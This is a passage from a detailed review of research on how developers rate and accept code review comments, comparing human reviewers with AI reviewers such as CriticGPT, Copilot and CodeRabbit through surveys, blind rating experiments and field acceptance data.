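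By that standard, a review is superficial if the reviewer comments only on what can be seen without understanding the change, even if every comment is correct and polite. Turzo and Bosu suspect that reviewers who are short of time resort to commenting on documentation because suggesting better wording takes less effort than finding a bug. In their data, reviewers of files with many explanatory comments were more likely to suggest documentation changes instead of reporting functional defects.

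Thoroughness is close to recall, and code authors are badly placed to judge it. If a reviewer misses the boundary error in `shipping_fee`, the review may look just like one of a correct function. Developers at Mozilla prized thoroughness, but another study of Mozilla, cited in Ahmed and Eisty's 2023 review, found that reviewers had missed bugs in 54% of the changes they reviewed.

### Complaints about AI reviewers

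More recent evidence concerns comments written by AI. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Only 1% of respondents had no experience with AI review.

Respondents complained about substance and presentation almost equally often. Among them, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time. Fewer reported nitpicking (42%), too many comments (39%) or inaccuracy (35%) that often. About a third said the AI often lacked knowledge that their team had never written down.

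Developers were less evenly split on remedies. Those who had tried several ways to improve AI review picked the most helpful ones, and the researchers estimated each remedy's chance of ranking first. Running several passes or several agents on the same change scored 0.20, while instructing the AI to adjust its comments' length, tone or format scored 0.01. This suggests that developers would rather have an AI reviewer find more problems than write less. But the scores also depend on how well each remedy works, and telling the AI to be brief may have little effect.

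Of the respondents who described how they had handled AI comments, 89% had checked whether a comment was valid, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful comments, and 51% had endorsed or elaborated on useful ones. A respondent who dismissed one comment and endorsed a hundred counts once in each group, so these figures don't show what share of comments respondents found useful.

Despite the complaints, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, and 4% said that it had made it worse. These are respondents' impressions, since Newman and colleagues didn't count the bugs that anyone found. At least half the time, 46% of respondents also worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. One interviewee said that some AI comments sound plausible but make no sense, and that authors introduce new problems by acting on them. A rule that judges comments by whether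 nearby code was edited would count these comments as useful.

Courtesy may be losing some of its importance. Among respondents, 31% agreed that authors now take comments about their code less personally, while 12% disagreed. Some interviewees felt freer to nitpick or to stop adjusting their tone, because authors often use AI agents to handle reviews.

### Why the ranking and the counts differ

Developers value bug reports most, but about three quarters of the valid complaints in most archives concern maintainability. In the OpenDev data, too, functional comments are the most valued but make up a small minority. The paper gives their share of the sample as 19% in its text, but the shares in its table add up to about 10%.

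One explanation is that developers describe an ideal. They know that code review is supposed to catch bugs, and it would be awkward to admit that they prefer comments about names. This would fit the ratings for logic errors, which respondents gave 4.51 stars when they read a definition but 3.71 when they read real comments. Across all types, though, the effect is modest. The six functional types in the ranking lead the six maintainability types by an average of 0.52 stars when respondents read definitions and 0.37 when they read real comments. The Microsoft developers, who rated comments on their own code, also favoured functional ones. The preference for functional comments is therefore probably real, though idealised answers may exaggerate it.

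Bugs may also be rare by the time code reaches review because testing has already removed some, but the 54% figure from Mozilla suggests that reviewers still miss many.

The ranking also reflects the value of individual comments, while the counts show how often each type occurs. In the OpenDev sample, about 33 of every 100 comments concern documentation, and at the average rating they would earn about 124 stars in total. About ten are functional comments, which would earn about 40. Developers can therefore prefer a functional comment to a documentation comment and still get more total value from documentation comments.

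That sum is only rough, because it treats a five-star comment as worth exactly five one-star comments. A report that prevents a long outage may be worth more than a hundred documentation fixes, but it can't be rated above five. Still, the difference between the value of each comment and the number of comments explains most of the tension, without assuming that developers are insincere. The numbers are so uneven partly because bugs are hard to find.

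### The limits of self-report

People who answer surveys about code review probably care about it more than those who don't. About 5% of the developers who received the OpenDev survey responded, and Newman and colleagues had a response rate of 9%. Collecting more opinions doesn't remove this problem. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, which they treat as arguments rather than records of practice. They warn that such writing over-represents vocal early adopters and includes advocacy by vendors.

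A more serious limit is that Turzo and Bosu left false alarms out of their survey because they assumed that these have no value. Their respondents therefore rated bug reports that the researchers had already vetted. An author who receives a critique has to judge it without that vetting. Someone who overlooks the line `total = 0` in `shipping_fee` could mistake the comment about a crash for a report of a serious functional defect and rate it as one. High ratings for bug reports show that developers value comments they believe are about bugs, but don't show how often those beliefs are correct.

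Respondents also rated comments one at a time, so they never had to say how many false alarms or nitpicks they would accept to find one more real bug. A developer might give five stars to the report of the boundary error, two to the comment about `p` and none to the false alarm. Those ratings don't show whether the developer would choose the critique that finds the bug but adds a false alarm, or the tidy one that misses the bug.

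## Blind ratings of critiques: the CriticGPT experiments

For OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues showed paid raters several critiques of the same program. The raters scored each critique overall and on whether it caught a known bug, made false claims or was too wordy.

The models in the study are now several generations old. CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, reviewed short Python answers from ChatGPT, not projects with several files. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The study is still useful because its raters judged bug-finding and overall quality on the same form.

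### The rating form

The raters came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Contractors from the same pool wrote the human critiques. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each one, and could run the code and look things up in manuals. Nobody rated their own work.

The code contained two kinds of reference bug. "Inserted" bugs were subtle errors that contractors added to ChatGPT's programs, checking that an AI critic sometimes missed them. "Detected" bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had caught. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

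For each program, a rater read a description of the reference bug and four critiques, without knowing who or what had written the critiques. The rater then answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows invented answers for the tidy critique of `shipping_fee`, which misses the bug, and for the full critique, which has all four comments.

| Question | 1 means | 7 means | Tidy critique | Full critique |
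|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the reference bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included | 1 | 7 |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned all | 1 | 7 |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes | 1 | 7 |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise | 7 | 5 |
| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best | ? | ? |

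The first five answers don't determine the last one. OpenAI told raters to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, but the paper gives no weights for these qualities. Raters also had to explain their scores in writing, and more experienced colleagues checked a sample of their work (14% of tasks for the median rater).

The overall score therefore partly measures how raters understood OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI had asked for concision, so high scores for concise critiques wouldn't show that programmers naturally like brevity. The score was also meant to reflect style and general usefulness. A ready-made fix or a confident tone could have raised it, but the form had no separate question about either.

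McAleese and colleagues then converted the scores into choices between pairs of critiques. If a rater gives four critiques overall scores of 6, 6, 3 and 2, the six possible pairs produce five wins and one tie, which counts as half a win for each side. The conversion discards the margin of each win, so 6 to 2 counts the same as 3 to 2, but raters are more consistent when they compare critiques of one program than when they score critiques of different programs.

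### How often raters preferred the models

On detected bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. They also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those from ordinary ChatGPT. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it, raters usually preferred the result to critiques contractors wrote without help.

| Bugs | Comparison | Win rate | 69% interval | Elo gap |
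|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | CriticGPT over human | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 91 |
| Detected | CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 90 |
| Detected | Human with CriticGPT over human | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 73 |
| Inserted | Models over human | Over 80% | Not stated | Over 240 |

The last column uses Elo points, the scale on which chess players are ranked. If two sources of critiques have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

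$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Solving for the gap gives

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{P}{1 - P}.$$

For a win rate of 62.8%, the ratio $P/(1-P)$ is 0.628/0.372, or about 1.69. Its base-10 logarithm is about 0.227, and multiplying by 400 gives 91 Elo points. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, so 91 Elo points correspond to a gap of about 0.52 between two reward-model scores.

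A lead of 91 points is moderate, since the human critique still wins 37 comparisons in 100, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 69% intervals extend about one standard error in each direction, so 95% intervals would be roughly twice as wide, and they would still lie above 50%.

The lead was much larger on inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught the most of these bugs, followed by ChatGPT and then the contractors, who caught substantially fewer than either model. Raters preferred the critiques in the same order. Across a range of model sizes, raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT and judged that it missed fewer inserted bugs.

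This is the study's best evidence that approval rises with bug-finding. The models' larger lead on inserted bugs also makes sense, because people find those bugs harder. But CriticGPT was trained mostly on code with inserted bugs, which may have helped it. ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the contractors, so that training can't fully explain the models' lead.

CriticGPT had another advantage, because its reward model had been trained to predict overall ratings from the same pool of raters who then judged its critiques. Its win rate therefore partly measures how well it was trained to please them.

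The human critiques also don't show the best that people can do. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models. They say the contractors' results were weak because, in order of importance, the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant Python library, and some bugs were hard.

### Nitpicks, false claims and length

The models' critiques contained many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than human critiques. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, and contractors working with CriticGPT produced fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than unaided contractors. Raters therefore tended to prefer critiques from sources that made more false claims, although OpenAI had told them to favour accuracy.

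The raters had recognised these claims as false when they gave their overall scores, because the hallucination rates come from their own answers on the form. They may have thought that a real bug was worth a few false alarms. That is reasonable for someone who already knows which claims are false, but a code author would have to spend time finding out. The rates exclude any false claims that the raters believed, so the true rates may be higher.

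Length also makes reviewers' preferences harder to interpret, because they might prefer a long critique for containing the bug or for looking thorough. In the training data with inserted bugs, model critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or parts of words) and human critiques averaged 126. Longer critiques were more likely to include the reference bug, but also nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

However, the 126-token average probably doesn't describe full reviews. Dividing the paper's totals by its averages gives about 7,300 human critiques and 21,900 model critiques. This three-to-one ratio matches the comparisons OpenAI used for training, in which a rater ranked three model critiques alongside their own description of the bug they had just inserted. Someone describing a single bug they planted has no reason to write much. The contractors who reviewed unfamiliar code for the evaluation also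 made fewer comments than the models, but McAleese and colleagues don't give the length of those reviews.

In these training comparisons, raters usually scored their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own. This bias doesn't affect the win rates in the table, because nobody rated their own critiques in the evaluation. But the inflated scores suggest that people favour a critique that matches what they already had in mind. A code author, who has a definite idea of what the code should do, may have a similar bias.

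A sample critique in the paper shows that a critique can identify a real bug and also contain padding. The code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`, and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. So would a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. CriticGPT suggested using `os.path.commonpath`, which would block similarly named folders but not symbolic links, because it doesn't follow links.

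CriticGPT's critique also faulted the function for opening files only for reading, though nobody had asked for it to write files. The critique ended with "these issues must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the severity of the other issues. A rater could sensibly prefer this critique, despite its padding, to a short one that missed the security problem.

False claims can be hard to recognise even in a short critique. In a sample about encryption, CriticGPT objected to the name the code used to import a library, and said the code did not check whether anyone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one comment on this code is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which, and a reader needs to know the library to tell.

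### Agreement between raters

Raters agreed most on whether a critique included the reference bug, and less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially on ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answers for which nobody had written a good description of the bug. They agreed significantly more on inserted bugs, where they had a description.

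The description probably helped, because it told raters what to look for. But inserted bugs are also more severe than detected ones on average, and a severe bug may make the choice easier even without a description. A test to separate the two effects would give two groups of raters the same code and critiques, and show the description to only one group.

Disagreement affects how to read a win rate. Suppose that CriticGPT's critique is better in every pair, but that each rater recognises this only 62.8% of the time, independently of the others. The win rate is 62.8%, and two raters agree on

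$$0.628^2 + 0.372^2 \approx 53\%$$

of pairs, hardly more than if they had tossed coins. Now suppose that CriticGPT's critique is better in 62.8% of pairs and the human critique is better in the rest, and that every rater can tell. The win rate is the same, but the raters always agree. In the first case a single preference judgment says very little about the critique, while in the second it says a lot.

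McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs partly because they expected problems with ratings that lack a reference bug. They warned that style affects preference rates, which may therefore overestimate how good a model is. They also thought that raters might struggle to check obscure claims or to notice important bugs that a critique had missed.

### How much each quality counted

Preference and bug-catching rose together when raters knew what the bug was, but the win rates don't show how much catching the bug contributed to the preference. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons between a model's critique and a human's, only the model catches the bug in 40, only the human catches it in 15, and both catch it or both miss it in the other 45.

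If raters always choose the critique that catches the bug when only one does, and otherwise choose at random, the model wins 40 of 100 comparisons outright and about half of the 45 in which neither critique has the advantage, for a win rate of 62.5%. Raters who ignore the bug and simply like the model's style 62.5% of the time would produce the same figure. The win rate in those 45 comparisons would distinguish the two groups, but the paper doesn't report it. It would be 50% for raters who care about the bug and 62.5% for those who like the style.

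A regression could use all the answers on the form. For two critiques of the same program, it would estimate the weights in

$$\Delta\text{overall} = w_1\,\Delta\text{bug} + w_2\,\Delta\text{completeness} + w_3\,\Delta\text{nitpick} + w_4\,\Delta\text{fake} + w_5\,\Delta\text{concision} + \text{error},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two critiques' scores on one question. A large $w_1$ would mean that catching the reference bug does much to raise the overall score. A strongly negative $w_4$ would mean that raters punish false claims. OpenAI collected the necessary ratings, but the paper doesn't report a regression.

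Such a regression would still have weaknesses. Long critiques tend to catch more bugs but also make more false claims, so the estimates would rely on the less common pairs that differ in only one of these. A rater who likes a critique may also score it generously on every question. Any effect of tone or a ready-made fix would end up in the error term, or in the weight of another quality correlated with it.

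Two of the reported comparisons give conflicting hints about whether raters penalized false claims. OpenAI says that raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT partly because it produced fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. If so, raters did penalize false claims. However, contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques also reduced the number of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, mostly by deleting comments, yet their critiques beat unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. The difference is within the margin of error, and the contractors may have deleted some true comments too, so this is only weak evidence that raters did not penalize false claims.

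### Choosing the correct program

A critique is meant to help someone judge the code, but raters can prefer one that doesn't. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help, using programming-competition problems where a set of tests shows whether a solution is correct. Contractors saw two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was correct without running the code. The researchers compared their accuracy with and without an AI critique of each solution.

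The critiques made no significant difference. The critic was an early version, about the size of GPT-4, and didn't have the search method that later helped CriticGPT write more thorough critiques. The researchers had also generated many solutions to each problem to find pairs that were hard for people, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. They suspect the critic couldn't find bugs this subtle.

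The result is therefore mainly about a weak critic, and doesn't show that people ignore good critiques. But it does show what happens when raters lack a description of the bug. Raters in the preference experiment could compare each claim with the known bug, while the contractor here had to decide which of two lists of complaints to believe. If the correct solution had no serious bugs, its critique could contain only nitpicks and false claims, but these might sound just as worrying as the complaints about the other solution.

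In another experiment, critiques did change people's judgments. CriticGPT reviewed many ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, someone looked at the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, that person said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When second raters scored "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave only 6% a rating that low.

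The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one covers only answers that CriticGPT's complaints had already marked as suspicious, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. Some reviewers may also have accepted false complaints, since OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem. There were no reference bugs to check against, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from real errors and how much from reviewers being persuaded by false complaints.

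### Later rating experiments

Since 2024, other researchers have asked people to rate or rank code critiques, usually with simpler forms and without reference bugs. *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) reports the closest parallel, a ranking experiment using 280 requests from Code Review Stack Exchange, where people post code for strangers to review. Four judges, who included computer science students and professional developers, ranked one review by GPT-3.5 Turbo against the three human reviews with the most votes. The reviews appeared in random order and without names, and the judges couldn't declare a tie.

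The judges put the AI review first more often than in any other position. They ranked it significantly better than the other reviews, even those the person asking had marked as the accepted answer. Among the human reviews, they favoured accepted and top-voted ones, as the website's users had, so they weren't ranking carelessly.

It is less clear why the judges preferred the AI's reviews. Heumüller and Ortmeier had told them to ignore style, but the AI's reviews had more polished grammar and wording, which may have revealed that an AI wrote them or made them more pleasant to read. Nobody checked the reviews against known bugs, so the AI could have won by finding more real problems or by describing minor ones better. The AI was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2025, so its success is a reason to suspect that polish mattered.

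The selection of reviews may also have helped the AI. To keep the judges' work manageable, the researchers dropped every request in which the code or any review was longer than 1,000 characters. This kept the reviews similar in length but excluded long human reviews, which may include the most thorough ones.

Heumüller and Ortmeier propose a better test, in which an AI model would rewrite the human reviews to be as polished as the AI reviews. Before collecting new rankings, the researchers would confirm that judges couldn't tell the two apart. If the AI reviews then lost their lead, polish probably explained it. If they kept it, the judges were probably responding to content, though reference bugs would still be needed to show that the content was correct.

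Two other studies add less. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), nine experts made 36 comparisons between reviews by four small Llama models. That is an average of six for each pair of models, too few to rank them reliably. For *CRScore* (2024), people rated reviews of 300 code changes for conciseness, comprehensiveness and relevance. Most automatic scores based on similarity to a reference review had little or no correlation with these ratings, so raters don't necessarily like a critique that resembles an archived comment.

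More recently, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, had experts rate 150 comments by 11 newer AI review tools on real pull requests. The experts saw each comment with the full code change but not the developer's response. The researchers don't mention hiding the tools' names, so the ratings may not have been blind. The experts gave 107 comments (71.3%) at least three out of five for overall quality, which the researchers count as useful. By the researchers' count, only 91 (60.7%) identified a real issue.

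At least 16 comments were therefore useful in the experts' view without counting as reports of a real issue. The experts called 34 comments inaccurate and 80 partially accurate. The researchers counted 55 of the partially accurate comments as real issues, because the experts' explanations showed that a later edit had already fixed the problem. The other 25 didn't count as real issues but still had some truth in them. All 16 could have come from that group, so the ratings don't prove that experts reward false claims. The experts also considered 148 of the 150 comments actionable, including nearly all the inaccurate ones, so knowing that a comment asks for a clear change is almost no help in judging whether it is correct.

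Experts can still disagree about a critique when they have a reference bug to compare it with. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three experienced developers each labelled 60 comments from a reviewer that used GPT-5.2. They decided whether each comment identified a known bug, made another valid suggestion, or was noise. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

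OpenAI's raters agreed fairly well on whether a critique caught the reference bug, but these developers also had to separate valid suggestions from noise. Developers may disagree about whether a request for an extra check is a sensible precaution or a waste of time. The developers described the labelling as complex and slow, although they had only 60 comments to judge and already knew the bug.

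## What developers accept from AI reviewers in real projects

Unlike the raters in the blind experiments, who had no stake in the code they judged, a code author in a live project decides whether to act on a comment and has to live with the result. AI reviewers now comment on so much public and company code that researchers can count tens of thousands of these decisions. Reported acceptance rates range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because researchers count different things.

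### Clicks, edits and replies

GitHub records when someone marks the conversation about a comment as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used this record to study 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 Python projects. Project members had resolved 72.9% of the comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% of those by Cursor and 54.8% of those by OpenAI's Codex.

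Clicking the button to resolve a conversation doesn't always mean approval, and developers also accept some comments without clicking it. The researchers read 470 unresolved conversations in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them (24%), the developer had accepted the comment, often with a word such as "Fixed" or "Done".

Other researchers checked whether developers changed the code after a comment. Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, studied 4,000 comments that an AI reviewer left on the software company Atlassian's own projects. They counted a comment as resolved if someone later changed the exact line it was attached to. Between 28.6% and 43.3% of comments were resolved, depending on their type. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers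 at OpenAI respond with a code change to 52.7% of the comments Codex leaves on the company's code.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* They used language models to check whether later changes to the file addressed each comment. A comment had to make a specific suggestion to count as a success, but nobody checked whether the suggestion was correct. The sample contained 4,486 comments by four tools that run as GitHub Actions, automated jobs that a project can attach to its pull requests. Developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of these comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of 1,166 human comments on the same projects in the same period.

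Those four tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind the models of late 2026, and two of them commented on whole files instead of particular lines. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in data through November 2025. In 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

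Developers' replies are a third kind of record. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that had received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of them and rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% led to a discussion within the team.

| Study | AI reviewer | What counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor, Codex | Someone marked the conversation resolved | 54.8–72.9% |
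| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex, inside OpenAI | The author responded with a code change | 52.7% |
| Goldman and colleagues | Atlassian's reviewer | Someone later changed the exact line | 28.6–43.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% of comments with replies |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI reviewers | The suggested code became part of the project | 16.6% |
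| Sun and colleagues | Four GitHub Actions | A later change dealt with the comment | 0.9–19.2% |

Acceptance rates also vary with the task. In a one-week trial of *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a tool that checks only for security problems, developers on one production line accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% on Java code.

Even a recorded edit may not reflect the developer's judgment. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied Kleene, a tool that developers at the Japanese company GA technologies run on their own code before anyone else reviews it. Kleene records a comment as "fixed" whether the developer changes the code or Kleene does so in automatic mode, which developers chose in 273 of 942 sessions. One edit can also be counted for several comments. Of 190 comments with a recorded change, 58 were on the same line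 as another such comment.

### Who answers and who stays silent

In the projects that Lin and colleagues chose, CodeRabbit left 332,693 comments on code, and only 9.3% received a reply. Developers accepted 11,297 comments in writing, or 3.4% of the total. If they also silently accepted every unanswered comment, the acceptance rate would be 94%. The true rate could be anywhere between these two figures, so CodeRabbit's 36.4%, which covers only comments with replies, is not comparable with Copilot's 72.9%, which includes unanswered comments.

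It isn't clear which way the missing replies bias the result. An author who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees has a reason to explain, especially since CodeRabbit stores developers' corrections for later reviews. This would make the replies too negative. But an author who thinks a comment is worthless may not bother to answer it, which would make the replies too positive. The projects were also unusual, because Lin and colleagues kept only those with more than 20 pull requests in which somebody had addressed CodeRabbit by name.

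The way replies were labelled probably made rejections look more common than they were. GPT-5.1 labelled most of the replies. Its instructions allowed the "discussion" label only if the developer called on another person by name, and it had to label every other reply that didn't accept the suggestion as a rejection. A developer who asked CodeRabbit for more detail would therefore have counted as rejecting the suggestion.

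Comments from other AI reviewers usually get no reply either. Zhong and colleagues found that 85–87% of the conversations an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. In the data on Copilot, Cursor and Codex, only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments (6.7%) got a reply.

Some companies give developers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to rate an AI reviewer's comments, but developers usually ignore them. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, an early AI reviewer that Google introduced in stages between 2022 and 2023 to point out departures from its written coding guidelines. Developers clicked a feedback button on about 10% of its comments in code reviews and 2% of those in their editors.

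Developers followed AutoCommenter's advice far more often than they said what they thought of it. In half of 6,000 cases, AutoCommenter no longer raised its comment on the version that the author merged. The researchers inspected 40 of these by hand and found that the author had fixed the problem directly in 80% of them, which gives a resolution rate of about 40%.

When developers react to an AI reviewer's comments, their reactions are mostly positive. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to Codex's comments are favourable, but they don't report how many comments get a reaction. At Atlassian, according to *HalluJudge* (2026), developers reacted to 557 of 2,000 AI comments, and 370 of those reactions (66%) were thumbs-up. For Meta's AI reviewer, *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) puts the positive share at about 60%. When Meta's engineers made that reviewer more precise,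 its share of positive votes tended to rise, but not in proportion. They suspect their test set was too small, and the weekly vote share is uncertain by ten points either way.

The Atlassian researchers took a thumbs-up as a sign that a comment wasn't a hallucination. That assumption is risky because a plausible false claim can fool a developer. A thumbs-down is just as ambiguous, since the comment may have been false, or true but not worth reading.

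### Bug reports and maintainability comments

Field data don't show developers accepting functional comments more often than maintainability comments, even though Turzo and Bosu's respondents rated bug reports above every kind of maintainability comment.

Cynthia and colleagues give the largest set of counts. For this analysis, they called a comment useful if a person had resolved it or said the problem was dealt with. Their counts can be pooled by type of comment and by whether the comment included replacement code that the code's author could apply with one click.

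| Type of comment | With replacement code | Without replacement code | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 74.4% of 9,485 | 61.3% of 13,367 | 66.7% of 22,852 |
| Maintainability | 76.1% of 20,147 | 68.9% of 9,873 | 73.8% of 30,020 |

Maintainability comments lead by seven percentage points, but two other differences explain part of the lead. One is the replacement code, which came with 67% of maintainability comments and only 42% of functional ones. If functional comments had included it as often as maintainability comments did, and authors had accepted each kind at the same rates as before, the functional rate would have been

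$$0.67 \times 74.4\% + 0.33 \times 61.3\% \approx 70\%.$$

That would remove about half of the gap.

The mix of tools matters too. Cursor and Codex wrote mostly about bugs, and developers resolved their comments less often than Copilot's, possibly for reasons unrelated to bugs, such as how each tool fits into a team's routine. As a rough check, if every Cursor and Codex comment was functional, removing them leaves Copilot with a functional rate of about 68–72% and an unchanged maintainability rate of 73.8%. The range depends on how many Cursor and Codex conversations an AI agent had closed, since the researchers excluded those. The two adjustments overlap, so they can't be added together, but the remaining gap is probably small.

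In the same paper, about 88% of the resolved comments by Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, but one passage mistakenly presents this figure as a resolution rate. Developers resolved only 54.8% of Codex's comments, and most of those were about bugs because nearly all of its comments are about bugs.

Developers who replied to CodeRabbit accepted functional and maintainability comments at nearly the same rate, 36.5% and 35.8%. In this sample, 75.9% of CodeRabbit's comments were functional, which reverses the usual ratio for human reviewers.

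At Atlassian, developers changed the line after 41.9% of comments about bugs, 43.3% of those about readability, 36.2% of those about maintainability in Atlassian's narrower sense, and 28.6% of those about design. The last three groups together had a rate of about 39%, three points below bug comments, but with 952 bug reports in the sample that difference could be chance. The exact-line rule also favours comments such as requests to rename a variable, which are usually attached to the line that has to change, over design comments, which a developer may address by editing another file. Goldman and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the comments, and it agreed only moderately with human labels, which would make any real difference between types harder to detect.

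Developers accepted maintainability comments more often than bug reports in one dataset, bug reports slightly more often in another, and both equally often in the third. None of the datasets shows the clear preference for bug reports that developers express in surveys. These results don't contradict the surveys, because respondents rated bug reports that researchers had already checked. Authors on live projects also receive false ones, so they can value true bug reports highly and still reject many of the reports they get.

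### Ready-made fixes, length and explanations

The field studies provide better evidence on ready-made fixes than OpenAI's CriticGPT ratings, because the rating form had no question about them. In the data on Copilot, Cursor and Codex, developers found 75.5% of comments with replacement code useful, compared with 64.6% of comments without it.

Cynthia and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a comment changes the odds of acceptance when the other measured features stay the same. Replacement code had the largest positive effect, with an odds ratio of 1.62. A comment with a 64.6% chance of acceptance has odds of 0.646/0.354, or about 1.82. Multiplying those odds by 1.62 gives 2.95, or a chance of about 75%.

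| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Includes replacement code | 1.62 |
| Cites a rule or convention | 1.14 |
| States the benefit of the change | 1.09 |
| Points to an example | 1.08 |
| Conciseness, per point out of ten | 1.06 |
| Relevance, per point out of ten | 1.05 |
| Clarity, per point out of ten | 1.02 |
| Length (on a logarithmic scale) | 0.93 |
| Contains any explanation | 0.59 |

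Length had a slight negative effect on usefulness. Useful comments averaged 617 characters and the others 807, but the medians were much closer, at 356 and 405. The effect was stronger for functional comments and wasn't statistically significant for maintainability comments. Clarity and relevance had little effect, but a language model scored both, so poor scores may be part of the reason.

Developers' apparent dislike of explanations comes from a small and unusual group of comments. Only 653 comments had no explanation, and developers found 83.7% of them useful. Most were about documentation, layout or names, where the author can see the point at once. For functional comments alone, including an explanation had no significant effect.

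The type of explanation may matter more for bug reports. Comments that described a scenario or stated a current problem were accepted slightly less often than those that cited a rule or a benefit. The boundary comment on `shipping_fee` describes a scenario, an order of exactly 50 euros, and many bug reports have to do the same. Still, the developers Bosu and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft especially valued reports of unusual cases, so the comments developers value highly aren't always the ones they accept most readily.

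Together, these features predict very little. The regression model's AUC was 0.58, which means it would score a randomly chosen useful comment higher than a randomly chosen unaccepted one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of what determines an author's response must therefore lie outside the measured features, and an obvious candidate is whether the comment is true.

In the GitHub Actions data, developers also addressed comments more often when they contained a lot of code. They addressed 4.2% of the specific AI comments that contained no code and 23.2% of those that were more than half code. For human comments, the rates were 71.2% and 89.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because developers can simply copy the code. They also found that shorter comments did slightly better. However, one of the four tools did much better than the rest, and its instructions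 were far more detailed than those of the most widely used tool, so the effect of code is hard to separate from the effect of the tool.

Neither study shows that adding a fix makes an author accept a comment. A tool can write replacement code more easily for a misspelt name than for a flaw that runs through several files, so authors may accept comments with replacement code more often because the problems are easier to fix. Researchers could settle this by posting the same comments with and without replacement code, chosen at random. They would also need to check the fixes, since authors may apply a bad one because it is convenient. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions made code longer and more complex than adopted human suggestions did. Some of the added code may be worthwhile, such as extra checks for invalid values, but the team also has to maintain it.

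### Why authors turn comments down

Lin and colleagues worked out categories by reading 297 comments and their replies, then had GPT-5.1 sort the remaining rejections in the same way.

| Reason the author gave | Share of 17,500 rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem doesn't exist | 43.3% |
| The author chose this imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The author prefers another style | 18.3% |
| The point is outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
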